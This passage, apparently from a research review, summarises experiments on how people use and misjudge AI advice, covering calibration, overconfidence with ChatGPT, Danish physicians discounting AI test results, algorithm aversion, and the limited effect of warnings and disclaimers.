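To decide when to follow advice, people also need a fair idea of their own ability. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this self-knowledge affects how much people gain from AI. In the study, 732 people in the United States looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely it was that each person was over 21. Half of those pictured were aged 16 to 19 and the rest 23 to 26, so the task was difficult but had a definite answer.

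The researchers randomly gave 493 of the participants AI advice on half the photographs. The advice was a percentage, such as a 70% chance that the person was over 21. Participants learned that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

Caplin and colleagues measured ability as the share of faces that a participant correctly judged, without help, to be over or under 21. They measured calibration as the gap between this share and the participant's average confidence. Someone who is 75% confident on average and gets 75% right has no gap. This kind of calibration concerns people's confidence in their own judgments, which is different from calibrated trust in an AI.

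AI advice raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. People whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more than others of equal ability. People whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less than others with equal calibration, since they had less to learn from the AI. We can use the published coefficients to calculate the expected gain for four kinds of participant, each one standard deviation above or below average on both measures.

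| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 10 points | 7 points |
| High ability | 5 points | 3 points |

The article appeared in *Management Science*. Its publisher's summary, *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (INFORMS, 2026), gives the same main results.

Unlike the emissions study, this design allows a comparison with people who never saw the AI. Among these 239 people, better calibration was not associated with higher accuracy once ability was held constant, so well-calibrated people do not seem to have been better at judging faces in some way that the ability measure missed. Scores on a short intelligence test did not explain the result either. But Caplin and colleagues could not assign calibration at random, so well-calibrated people may have gained more because of some related skill, such as comfort with percentages.

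About 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, like Carla in the earlier example, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. So for most people, being better calibrated at a given level of ability meant being less confident. Of the people who saw the AI's advice, 68% did worse than if they had always followed it.

Self-doubt can hurt performance too. Caplin and colleagues found that more confident people were at a greater disadvantage on faces the AI got right, and less confident people on faces it got wrong. Lower confidence was mostly useful here because the AI was better than nearly everyone. In the emissions study, the AI was wrong more often than right, so the workers who doubted it did better. In both studies, the people who did better tended to give more weight to the better source.

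Caplin and colleagues also estimated what would happen if everyone knew their own ability perfectly. AI advice had narrowed the accuracy gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles by 34%. In the simulation, perfect calibration increased this reduction to 61%, because weaker participants tended to be the worst calibrated. The estimate assumes that calibration itself produces the larger gains and that people can become calibrated without changing in any other way. It does not address whether training can achieve this.

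The same pattern may hold among experts, though the evidence is weaker. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed existing data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. On average, their agreement with a panel of five experts rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Among radiologists of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more, as much as the average gain. But the result was not statistically significant when Martin looked only at the largest of the three experimental designs (p = 0.17) or used a finer measure of calibration (p = 0.24). Martin also co-wrote the original study, as he discloses, so a test by an independent team would be valuable.

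### Overestimating work done with ChatGPT

Knowing one's unaided ability is less useful when the AI does most of the work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied people who used ChatGPT with GPT-4o to answer logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. They asked participants to estimate how well they had done and offered extra pay for accurate estimates.

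The first study had 246 participants and 20 questions. People using ChatGPT typically thought they had answered about 17 correctly, but the actual number was close to 13, according to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, an online summary of the research. They still answered about three more questions correctly than people without AI, according to the radio station WBUR (2026). A second study with 452 people replicated the findings.

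Most users asked ChatGPT only once per question and often just pasted the question in and accepted the answer, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. A person who works this way and then guesses her own score is largely guessing ChatGPT's score. On this reading, users thought ChatGPT was right on about 85% of these questions, when it was right on about 65%. This would also explain why weak and strong performers overestimated themselves to a similar degree, when weak performers normally do so more.

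More doubt would have made these people's estimates more accurate, but it would not necessarily have improved their answers. Judging by the results of people who worked alone, someone who distrusted ChatGPT enough to stop using it would have got about three more questions wrong. Someone who kept using it could have done better only by finding and correcting some of the seven or so wrong answers. Doubt might have given her a reason to look for them, but she would still have had to solve hard logic problems.

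Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately and were more overconfident. Aalto University describes these people as considering themselves more AI literate. If so, both measures depend on self-ratings, and people who rate their knowledge of AI highly may also rate their test performance highly. The correlation therefore does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it is a reason for caution about treating self-rated AI literacy as a sign that someone can judge AI answers well.

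How far users misjudge their own scores, and in which direction, also depends on the model. If a newer system answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly, users who accepted its answers and guessed that they had got 17 right would be underestimating their scores.

### Trust, expertise and the quality of the work

Much professional work, unlike logic questions, has no single right answer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as they used an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps of a task by itself. The group consisted of five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees were likely to leave a company, an exercise taken from a real hiring process.

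The instructions said that the data contained no record of who had left, so participants had to invent a reasonable substitute, such as a pattern of activity that might suggest someone was about to resign. When given only the instructions, the AI agent tended to build the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. The resulting model could appear more than 90% accurate even though it was useless for predicting who would leave. Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of those models had this flaw, and none of the people who submitted them noticed it.

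Before the task, Ma and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI with data analysis and how comfortable they were delegating to it. People with more trust finished more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53). But the graders did not give their work significantly higher or lower marks for completeness or validity. With only 20 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality.

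Scepticism is also almost impossible to separate from inexperience in this sample. Five of the six people Ma and colleagues placed in the low-trust group were novices in data science. The only sceptical expert pasted the instructions into the agent, let it do the work and reviewed the result superficially. Two other participants, both data scientists with close to average trust in AI, recognised the problem with the substitute data when answering questions afterwards.

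The participant with the least trust was a designer. She disliked relying on the agent but did not know enough about data analysis to work without it. After reading its output, she said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Her notebook scored 38% for validity. She was sceptical of the agent but lacked the knowledge to check its work effectively.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether people were as involved during the task as they said they were when working with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. The comparison is imperfect because people had described their usual work, and the task was unfamiliar to many of them. Still, it is another reason not to take people's accounts of how they use AI at face value.

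Participants' behaviour was more closely related to how much they learned. Those who made more of the decisions themselves understood the resulting model better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of the task (−0.59). The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. With a deadline of several days, as in the original hiring exercise, the careful participants might have finished.

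## Experiments on whether people favour human judgement, and what it costs

Unlike the attitude surveys, experiments can show whether a low opinion of AI changes how people use its advice. Researchers give everyone the same advice but tell each person, at random, that it came from an AI or from another source. Any difference in how much the groups follow the advice is therefore due to the label.

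People show a pro-human bias when they give advice from an AI less weight than advice from a person. Giving it less weight than information from an instrument shows a reluctance to use AI but not a preference for human judgement. People may also give both sources too little weight, so the most useful experiments establish how much weight the advice deserved.

### One test result under two names

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. (Shan Huang, the lead author, is not the Huang who co-wrote the delegation model.) The physicians worked at about a fifth of the country's primary care clinics, and the invitation to take part did not mention AI. For each of six cases, they read about the patient's symptoms and background, estimated the probability of an infection and decided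 whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative test result and answered both questions again.

Some physicians, chosen at random, received the result of a urine dipstick, a test strip they use routinely. The others received the result of a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. The researchers asked them to assume that the tool had clinical approval. Both groups learned that their test detected 80% of infections and cleared 60% of patients who had none.

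These two figures determine how far a physician should change her estimate. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), while a negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so a negative result is stronger evidence. A physician who starts at 50% should raise her estimate to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one, whichever test she used.

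On average, physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but about 10.9 points, or 41% less, after an AI result. The researchers also estimated how physicians responded to each kind of result, and we can use their coefficients to calculate where a physician who started at 50% would typically end up.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
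| Correct estimate | 67% | 25% |
| Typical estimate with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Typical estimate with the AI | 65% | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI, they came close after a positive result but adjusted their judgement much too little after a negative one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Medical students learn that a negative result on this dipstick helps to rule out an infection, but they learn no such rule for an AI tool, and physicians did not work it out from the accuracy figures alone. Fear of missing an infection is a weaker explanation, because it should also have made them wary of a negative dipstick.

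The difference affected treatment. Physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Prescribing after a negative result was 31% higher with the AI, although this estimate is less certain (p = 0.09). There was no clear difference after positive results. If the stated accuracy figures are right, discounting the AI would mainly harm patients who take antibiotics they do not need, and the public through antibiotic resistance. The patients were invented, so the researchers could not count mistaken prescriptions.

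### The physicians who ignored the AI

Much of the gap came from the roughly 34% of physicians in the AI group who hardly reacted to the tool, changing their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. Only 7% of the dipstick group reacted as little to their results. The other physicians in the AI group gave the tool's positive results as much weight as the dipstick group gave a positive dipstick, but they still underweighted the tool's negative results.

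Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national health records to find out who the non-users were. The non-users did not differ noticeably from the others in age, sex or familiarity with generative AI. Their clinics did no worse on measures of prescribing quality, such as adherence to guidelines and avoidable hospital admissions, but relied more on telephone consultations and less on email, video and microscopes.

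The physicians also explained in their own words how they decided whether to use the result. Those who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it drew on more data than they had, were more likely to use it. Those who distrusted the tool or AI in general, or who complained that they could not see how it worked, were more likely to ignore it. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are almost unknown in Denmark.

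The physicians' scepticism was almost entirely general, because they had no reason to suspect one AI result more than another. Those who doubted the tool ignored information that would have improved their estimates.

The sceptics had never used the tool and had only the researchers' word for its accuracy, and a physician who waits for a track record before relying on a new tool is not obviously biased. But they did not simply think the dipstick was more accurate than stated. Before the experiment, physicians on average estimated its accuracy to be slightly below the figures they later received, and the gap between the two groups was almost the same among those with the lowest estimates.

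Physicians could also defend giving the AI's prediction less weight than a new measurement, because the AI based it partly on the patient's history, some of which they had already considered in their first estimates. But the second part of the experiment suggests that physicians do not usually adjust for this overlap.

In three further cases, the physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added little or nothing. The others learned that the two results were independent. The first group should have changed their estimates by about seven points less than the second, but both groups changed them by nearly the same amount. In comparable cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result almost doubled the rate of prescribing. The physicians did not allow for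 the overlap even though every screen included a note about it, so they would probably not allow for a less obvious overlap without a reminder.

The experiment does not show how much of the discount was due to AI and how much to novelty. A third group given an unfamiliar chemical test of the same accuracy would have helped separate the two. Physicians also received no feedback, so some might have come to trust the tool after a month of seeing its predictions confirmed. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

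### Aversion and appreciation in earlier experiments

Earlier experiments compared algorithms with people directly, and their results are often cited on opposite sides of this question. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) is the usual source for algorithm aversion. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants in that study chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or on human ones, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, although it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes. This made their forecasts less accurate. Participants who had not seen any results either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference. The experiments therefore show a reaction to visible errors, and later writers were wrong to cite them as proof of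 a general dislike of algorithms.

Logg and colleagues changed only the label on the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and could then revise their guess. The advice was the average of earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either other people or an algorithm. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The algorithm label also increased the weight people gave to advice on the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and on whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average these researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

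In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice combined the guesses of 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway towards the person's guess and almost all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved only 24% of the way towards the person's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. They preferred the algorithm, but by much less than its accuracy warranted, so they showed both algorithm appreciation and a pro-human bias.

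An experiment that compares only a "human" label with an "AI" label also cannot separate aversion to AI from the favouritism towards humans that Zhang and Gosline found in ratings of advertising texts. Either would produce a difference between the two groups, so the experiment needs a third group that sees no label.

A meta-analysis explains some of the disagreement. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of the research, reports that people who must choose whether to follow a recommendation generally prefer human advice, while those who only evaluate the content show no significant preference. For example, people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human adviser but are less likely to adopt it. The preference for human advice weakens when the decision has little personal relevance.

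This last finding may help explain why the participants in *Algorithm appreciation* preferred the algorithm even though they had to act on its advice. Few people care much about a stranger's weight or next week's music charts. But the distinction does not explain everything, because the people who rated advertising texts were bystanders and still favoured the ones with a human label. A preference for human advice also does not show that anyone made a worse decision.

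### Distrust of AI or faith in oneself

People who reject an AI's advice may be overrating themselves rather than underrating the AI. Most people underuse advice from any source. When two people are about equally well informed, each should usually move halfway towards the other's estimate, but Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets on how people take advice. Of the features it examined, only information about the adviser that hinted at the quality of the advice independently predicted how much weight people gave it. People may treat the word "algorithm" as such a hint, which would lead them to give advice more weight in some tasks and less in others.

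One experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* separates distrust of algorithms from attachment to one's own judgement fairly directly. The researchers asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, so the drop came from people's attachment to their own judgement.

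Expertise seems to strengthen this attachment. In the same series, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms. Members of the public gave the algorithm's advice more weight and made more accurate forecasts with it than the professionals did. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because the comparison covers only three forecasts and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

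Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both errors in one experiment, and their August 2026 revision adds estimates for newer AI. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and about 65% were true. They could search the web and received 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a further prize for accurate probability estimates. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, without web access. The researchers adjusted its output so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true, and they explained this to participants.

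In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on screen. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But when the AI was undecided, people got about 62% right, compared with about 50% if they had followed it. When it was fairly confident, giving a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

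In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged statements under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People see no AI probability for the statement | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability and make every decision | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest with its probability on screen | 74.9% |

People therefore did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done even better if they had been unable to overrule it when its confidence was high.

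To find out why people overruled the AI, Agarwal and colleagues first used answers given without the AI's probability to measure how informative people's own evidence was. They then estimated how much weight people gave that evidence and the AI's probability when they had both. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, people gave the AI's probability about 0.8 and their own evidence about 1.6.

Suppose a statement is initially equally likely to be true or false. A participant's own research favours "true" by two to one, while the AI favours "false" by three to one. The correct combined odds are three to two in favour of "false", but if she used the typical weights, she would put the chance of "true" at 56% and get the answer wrong. Correcting only the weight she gives the AI would still leave her leaning very slightly towards "true", whereas correcting only the weight she gives her own research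 would lower her estimate to 45% and lead her to the right answer.

Across the whole experiment, too, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1, and correcting both by 2.2. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. But other answers also point to overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

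Most of these people therefore had a problem like Carla's, not Ben's. They needed to doubt their own research more. Telling them that the AI was better than they thought would have helped little, and making them more sceptical of it would have made things worse.

For the Danish physicians, the source of the test result mattered apart from any overconfidence. They were randomly assigned to see either an AI result or a dipstick result, so the two groups should have been equally confident in their own judgement. Overconfidence would have made both groups underuse their test, but the dipstick group used theirs almost perfectly. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight but were not overconfident. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more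 open to advice but overrate themselves. The national security professionals only partly fit this pattern, because they discounted human advice too.

In the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how overruling the AI affects accuracy as the AI improves. They tested newer models on 5,000 of the statements and predicted how accurate people would be when using them, assuming that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision raises predicted accuracy from 73.3% to 74.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model with web access, letting people decide lowers predicted accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%.

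### How one odd mistake becomes a general doubt

People who have used an AI may still misjudge it, because they tend to interpret its mistakes as they would a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. People assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and that easy ones are easy for both.

This is a sensible way to judge people's ability. Suppose a good maths student fails 2% of easy problems and a weak one fails 20%. Failing an easy problem is ten times as likely for the weak student, so it is strong evidence of weakness. On hard problems, where the good student fails 50% and the weak one 80%, a failure is much weaker evidence. But if an AI's mistakes have nothing to do with what people find hard, failing an easy problem is no better evidence of its general ability than failing a hard one.

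In their first experiment, the researchers gave 414 maths problems from international school tests to ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%, and ChatGPT was about as likely to fail a problem that most people solved as one that most people failed. Another 911 people then predicted how ChatGPT would do. For every ten percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about three points. Seeing ChatGPT fail lowered their confidence in it more if the problem was easy for humans, and seeing it succeed raised their confidence more if the problem was hard for humans.

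Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction among 905 current and expectant parents, who read conversations with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but the parents saw only useless ones, some of them stranger than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither an answer about where to install the seat nor one about brands of baby food helps, but the first is a more understandable mistake. The stranger answers made people lose much more trust in the chatbot as a whole. When the researchers later let them choose a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

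In this way, justified doubt about one answer can lead people to doubt all of them without good reason. Projection may also help explain why people in the older forecasting experiments judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than human ones, although those experiments did not test for it.

Projection can also make people rely on AI too much. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned maths problems to a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. Humans got 78% of the easier problems right and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. But someone who sees the AI beat humans on hard problems may conclude that it is also better on easy ones.

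After 60 rounds, participants chose who would answer a final ten problems of each type. The best policy was to use the AI for the type it was better at and humans for the other, which would get about 14.4 of the 20 problems right. Using the AI for everything would get about 13.2 right, and using humans for everything about 10.1. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% found the best policy. The plain presentation led more people to use the AI selectively, rather than simply making them more sceptical of it, though the groups were small, with fewer than 60 people each.

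## Experiments that warn people or tell them to be sceptical

Experiments with labels show how people act on the opinion of AI they already hold. To test whether more scepticism would help, researchers have to make some people more sceptical. They tell a randomly chosen group that the AI may be wrong, then compare its members' decisions with those of people given a more neutral message.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

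Peters and Scharlau designed their image-sorting study mainly for this purpose. They ran two tasks, each once in a laboratory and once online, making four experiments. In one task, people learned two categories of coloured shapes from examples and then sorted shapes into them. In the other, people judged whether pictures of faces and objects were photographs or AI-generated.

Before the session with advice, the researchers told all 131 participants that the mock AI had done very well in a test but could still make errors, and that they should use its classifications. They told about half of the participants that the AI's errors can be obvious to people, and that human intuition is useful for spotting even the less obvious ones. They also advised this group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

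The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end of the session. In the middle, its accuracy fell in three steps to about 45%, so the sceptical group had many chances to catch wrong advice.

The main measure was d′, which reflects how well people could tell the two kinds of image apart. The table shows how d′ changed from the session without advice to the session with advice. We calculated the last row from the published counts.

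| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change in d′ | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Correct final answers | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Correct advice improved d′ slightly less in the sceptical group, and the analysis suggests that this difference was real. Wrong advice harmed both groups almost equally. Even in the middle of the session, when the AI was right only about 60% of the time, d′ was 1.4 with the sceptical instruction and 1.3 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

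Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they report no change, with a small tendency to worsen. The discussion is closer to the data, since the plausible ranges for the two overall gains largely overlap. Results also differed across the four experiments. People who sorted shapes in the laboratory did slightly better with the instruction, people who sorted the same shapes online did slightly worse, and the instruction did not help on the task with fake images in either setting.

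The acceptance rates show why a little extra doubt did not help. For the doubt to avoid doing net harm with this AI, acceptance of wrong advice had to fall about four times as far as acceptance of right advice. It fell only about two and a half times as far, by 1.8 percentage points compared with 0.7. Both drops are small enough to be chance, so the more cautious reading is that the instruction barely changed what people did.

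The text may not have changed what participants thought, either, since the two groups gave similar ratings of trust and distrust throughout the session. The neutral group had also heard that the AI could make errors, so the experiment compared a mild caution with a stronger one. It is good evidence that this text did not help, but weaker evidence about the effect of actually becoming more sceptical.

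Participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less from right advice (−0.26), as we would expect if they doubted the advice in general. But they rated their distrust during the task, so how they had been using the advice may have partly caused it.

### Warnings on a task that people can do themselves

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. Their participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Participants classified 60 samples with labels from a mock AI, then another 25 without it. The AI mislabelled ten of the first 60, all of which had the same proportions of dark and light cells.

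Vicente and Matute had earlier found that people continue to make this kind of systematic mistake after the AI is removed, which they call acquiring the AI's bias. In the first of the new experiments, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The others read only that such systems can help to reduce human error.

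The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
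| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, AI never on | 4% | 6% |

Every comparison favours the warning, but the evidence is strong only in the second experiment, where the groups differed clearly overall (p = 0.005). In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group only in the second half of the session with the AI. By then, the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more, while the warned group had stayed cautious.

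Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state an AI's error rate ("20% wrong") than its accuracy ("80% correct"), but the difference between the two was not statistically significant in their data. Kim and Song, whose earlier experiments they cite, found that either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

In the third experiment, the warning did little while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, the error rates of the warned and unwarned groups (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute still infer that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two groups can have similar error rates and yet only one of them differ significantly from a third. The warning may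 well have helped, but this experiment does not establish that it did.

People who had read a warning were about as accurate as the others on samples that the AI labelled correctly. We estimate from the published error rates that people in the second experiment classified 96% of all samples correctly with the warning and 94% without it. The AI itself was right 83% of the time.

### Why the two studies differ

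Both research teams gave their message once, before the advice began, so differences in timing can't explain the results. The AI's overall error rate was also similar, at 17% in the tissue task and 20% in the image task.

The content of the messages is a more plausible explanation. In the second and third tissue experiments, people who weren't warned had heard only good things about the AI, so the warning gave the others new information. In the image study, both groups knew that the AI made mistakes, and the sceptical group was mainly encouraged to act on that knowledge.

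The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. Anyone who doubted a tissue label could look at the cells again and usually see the answer. In the third experiment, people working without the AI classified about 97% of the samples correctly, far more than the AI did. Participants in the image study sorted only 66% correctly on their own, while the AI was right about 80% of the time. Those who doubted the AI and looked again at a shape or a face often had no better answer.

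The tissue errors were also predictable, whereas those in the image study occurred at random. A person who had caught one tissue error could watch for samples with the same mix of colours. The studies differ in all these respects, so we cannot say how much each difference contributed. Still, the results fit the theory, since only the people in the tissue task were more accurate than the AI they doubted.

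Knowing how often the AI was wrong did not protect people by itself. At the end of the first tissue experiment, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the estimates of people who had read "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%). But the uninformed group had made the most mistakes and accepted wrong labels that they could have corrected by looking at the picture.

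### Disclaimers in chatbots

Chatbots often come with a notice that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau suggest that this notice may be more effective than an instruction given before a session, because it can stay on the screen while people read the answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas were in one photographed jar and how many jellybeans were in another. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. They could earn a bonus for accuracy at both stages.

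One group saw the plain advice, and a second saw it with a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlighting on the words where model uncertainty was highest. The fourth received an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

These changes could reduce over-reliance, but they generally also made people use less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed the AI more selectively when it was right, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the advice. On both tasks, the implicit answer helped people keep their own answers when these were better, but it made them take significantly longer.

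Only one of the three changes worked, and on only one of the two tasks, which is modest support for disclaimers, particularly as each person answered only two questions of each kind. The results may have differed between the tasks because a wrong answer to a logic question is no help, while a wrong estimate of the number of jellybeans can still be better than a person's own guess. If the jar holds 856 and someone guesses 300, advice of 600 is badly wrong but would bring her closer to the truth.

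Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the AI's advice well. It generally rose more after they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than after they chose correctly. Someone who decides whether to check an answer by how certain they feel could therefore skip the checks that matter most.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's standard warning in a randomised trial, *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. Medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, some with the warning and some without it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how far students followed the diagnostic advice. The students may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes, in which case they learned nothing new from the warning. It also gave them no reason to question one diagnosis more than another.

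Stronger messages can make people more sceptical of AI without helping them resist its errors. Spearing and colleagues (2025), covered in the same review, tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims it had written. Participants came to trust AI less as a source of information, but the false claims influenced them no less.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They find it more promising to describe where a particular AI tends to fail, although the evidence is limited. They add that organisations that post a disclaimer usually advertise the same system as reliable, which may cancel out the warning.

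Their judgement of general warnings is based on only a few direct tests. Their table includes the studies by Bo, Kıyak and Spearing and their colleagues, but not the image study or the tissue experiments. Adding these makes the evidence more mixed but not much more favourable to warnings, because the warnings that worked best were for an easy task on which people outperformed the AI.

Warnings can also discourage people from using a good system. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which participants trusted a fair AI model less when it came with a warning about bias. The researchers recommend that warnings match a model's real accuracy. This is difficult for a company whose chatbot shows the same notice on simple questions and very hard ones.

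### When people do not believe the warning

A warning can fail because people don't believe it applies to them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this at Aalto University in Finland. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half of the session, participants believed an AI was adjusting the pace of the task to their stress levels, but there was no AI and the pace varied at random throughout.

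Some participants read beforehand that the AI system was reliable and had improved people's performance. The others read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups still expected to do better with the AI. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it.

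Their actual performance was also slightly better when they believed the AI was on. They identified 90.1% of the letters correctly instead of 89.4% and responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611. The negative description made no clear difference to accuracy or speed. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system.

A second study, with 90 people online, suggests that careful reading makes some difference. Everyone read the negative description, but only about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. That group no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, although they still expected to be faster and to perform somewhat better overall. The university's account, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, describes this as a replication with similar results, but does not mention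 that the online participants never did the letter task. The study therefore replicated only the finding about expectations.

The idea that an imaginary AI improves performance also needs evidence from other tasks. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles with a similar sham system. What they were told about the system affected how well they thought they had done but did not significantly affect their error rate.

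Neither sham system gave any answers, so the experiments could not test whether people would accept wrong ones. They are mainly useful for interpreting warnings that fail. If people still expect good results after reading that a system is bad, their behaviour shows little about what they would do if they believed the warning.

### Making wrong answers costly

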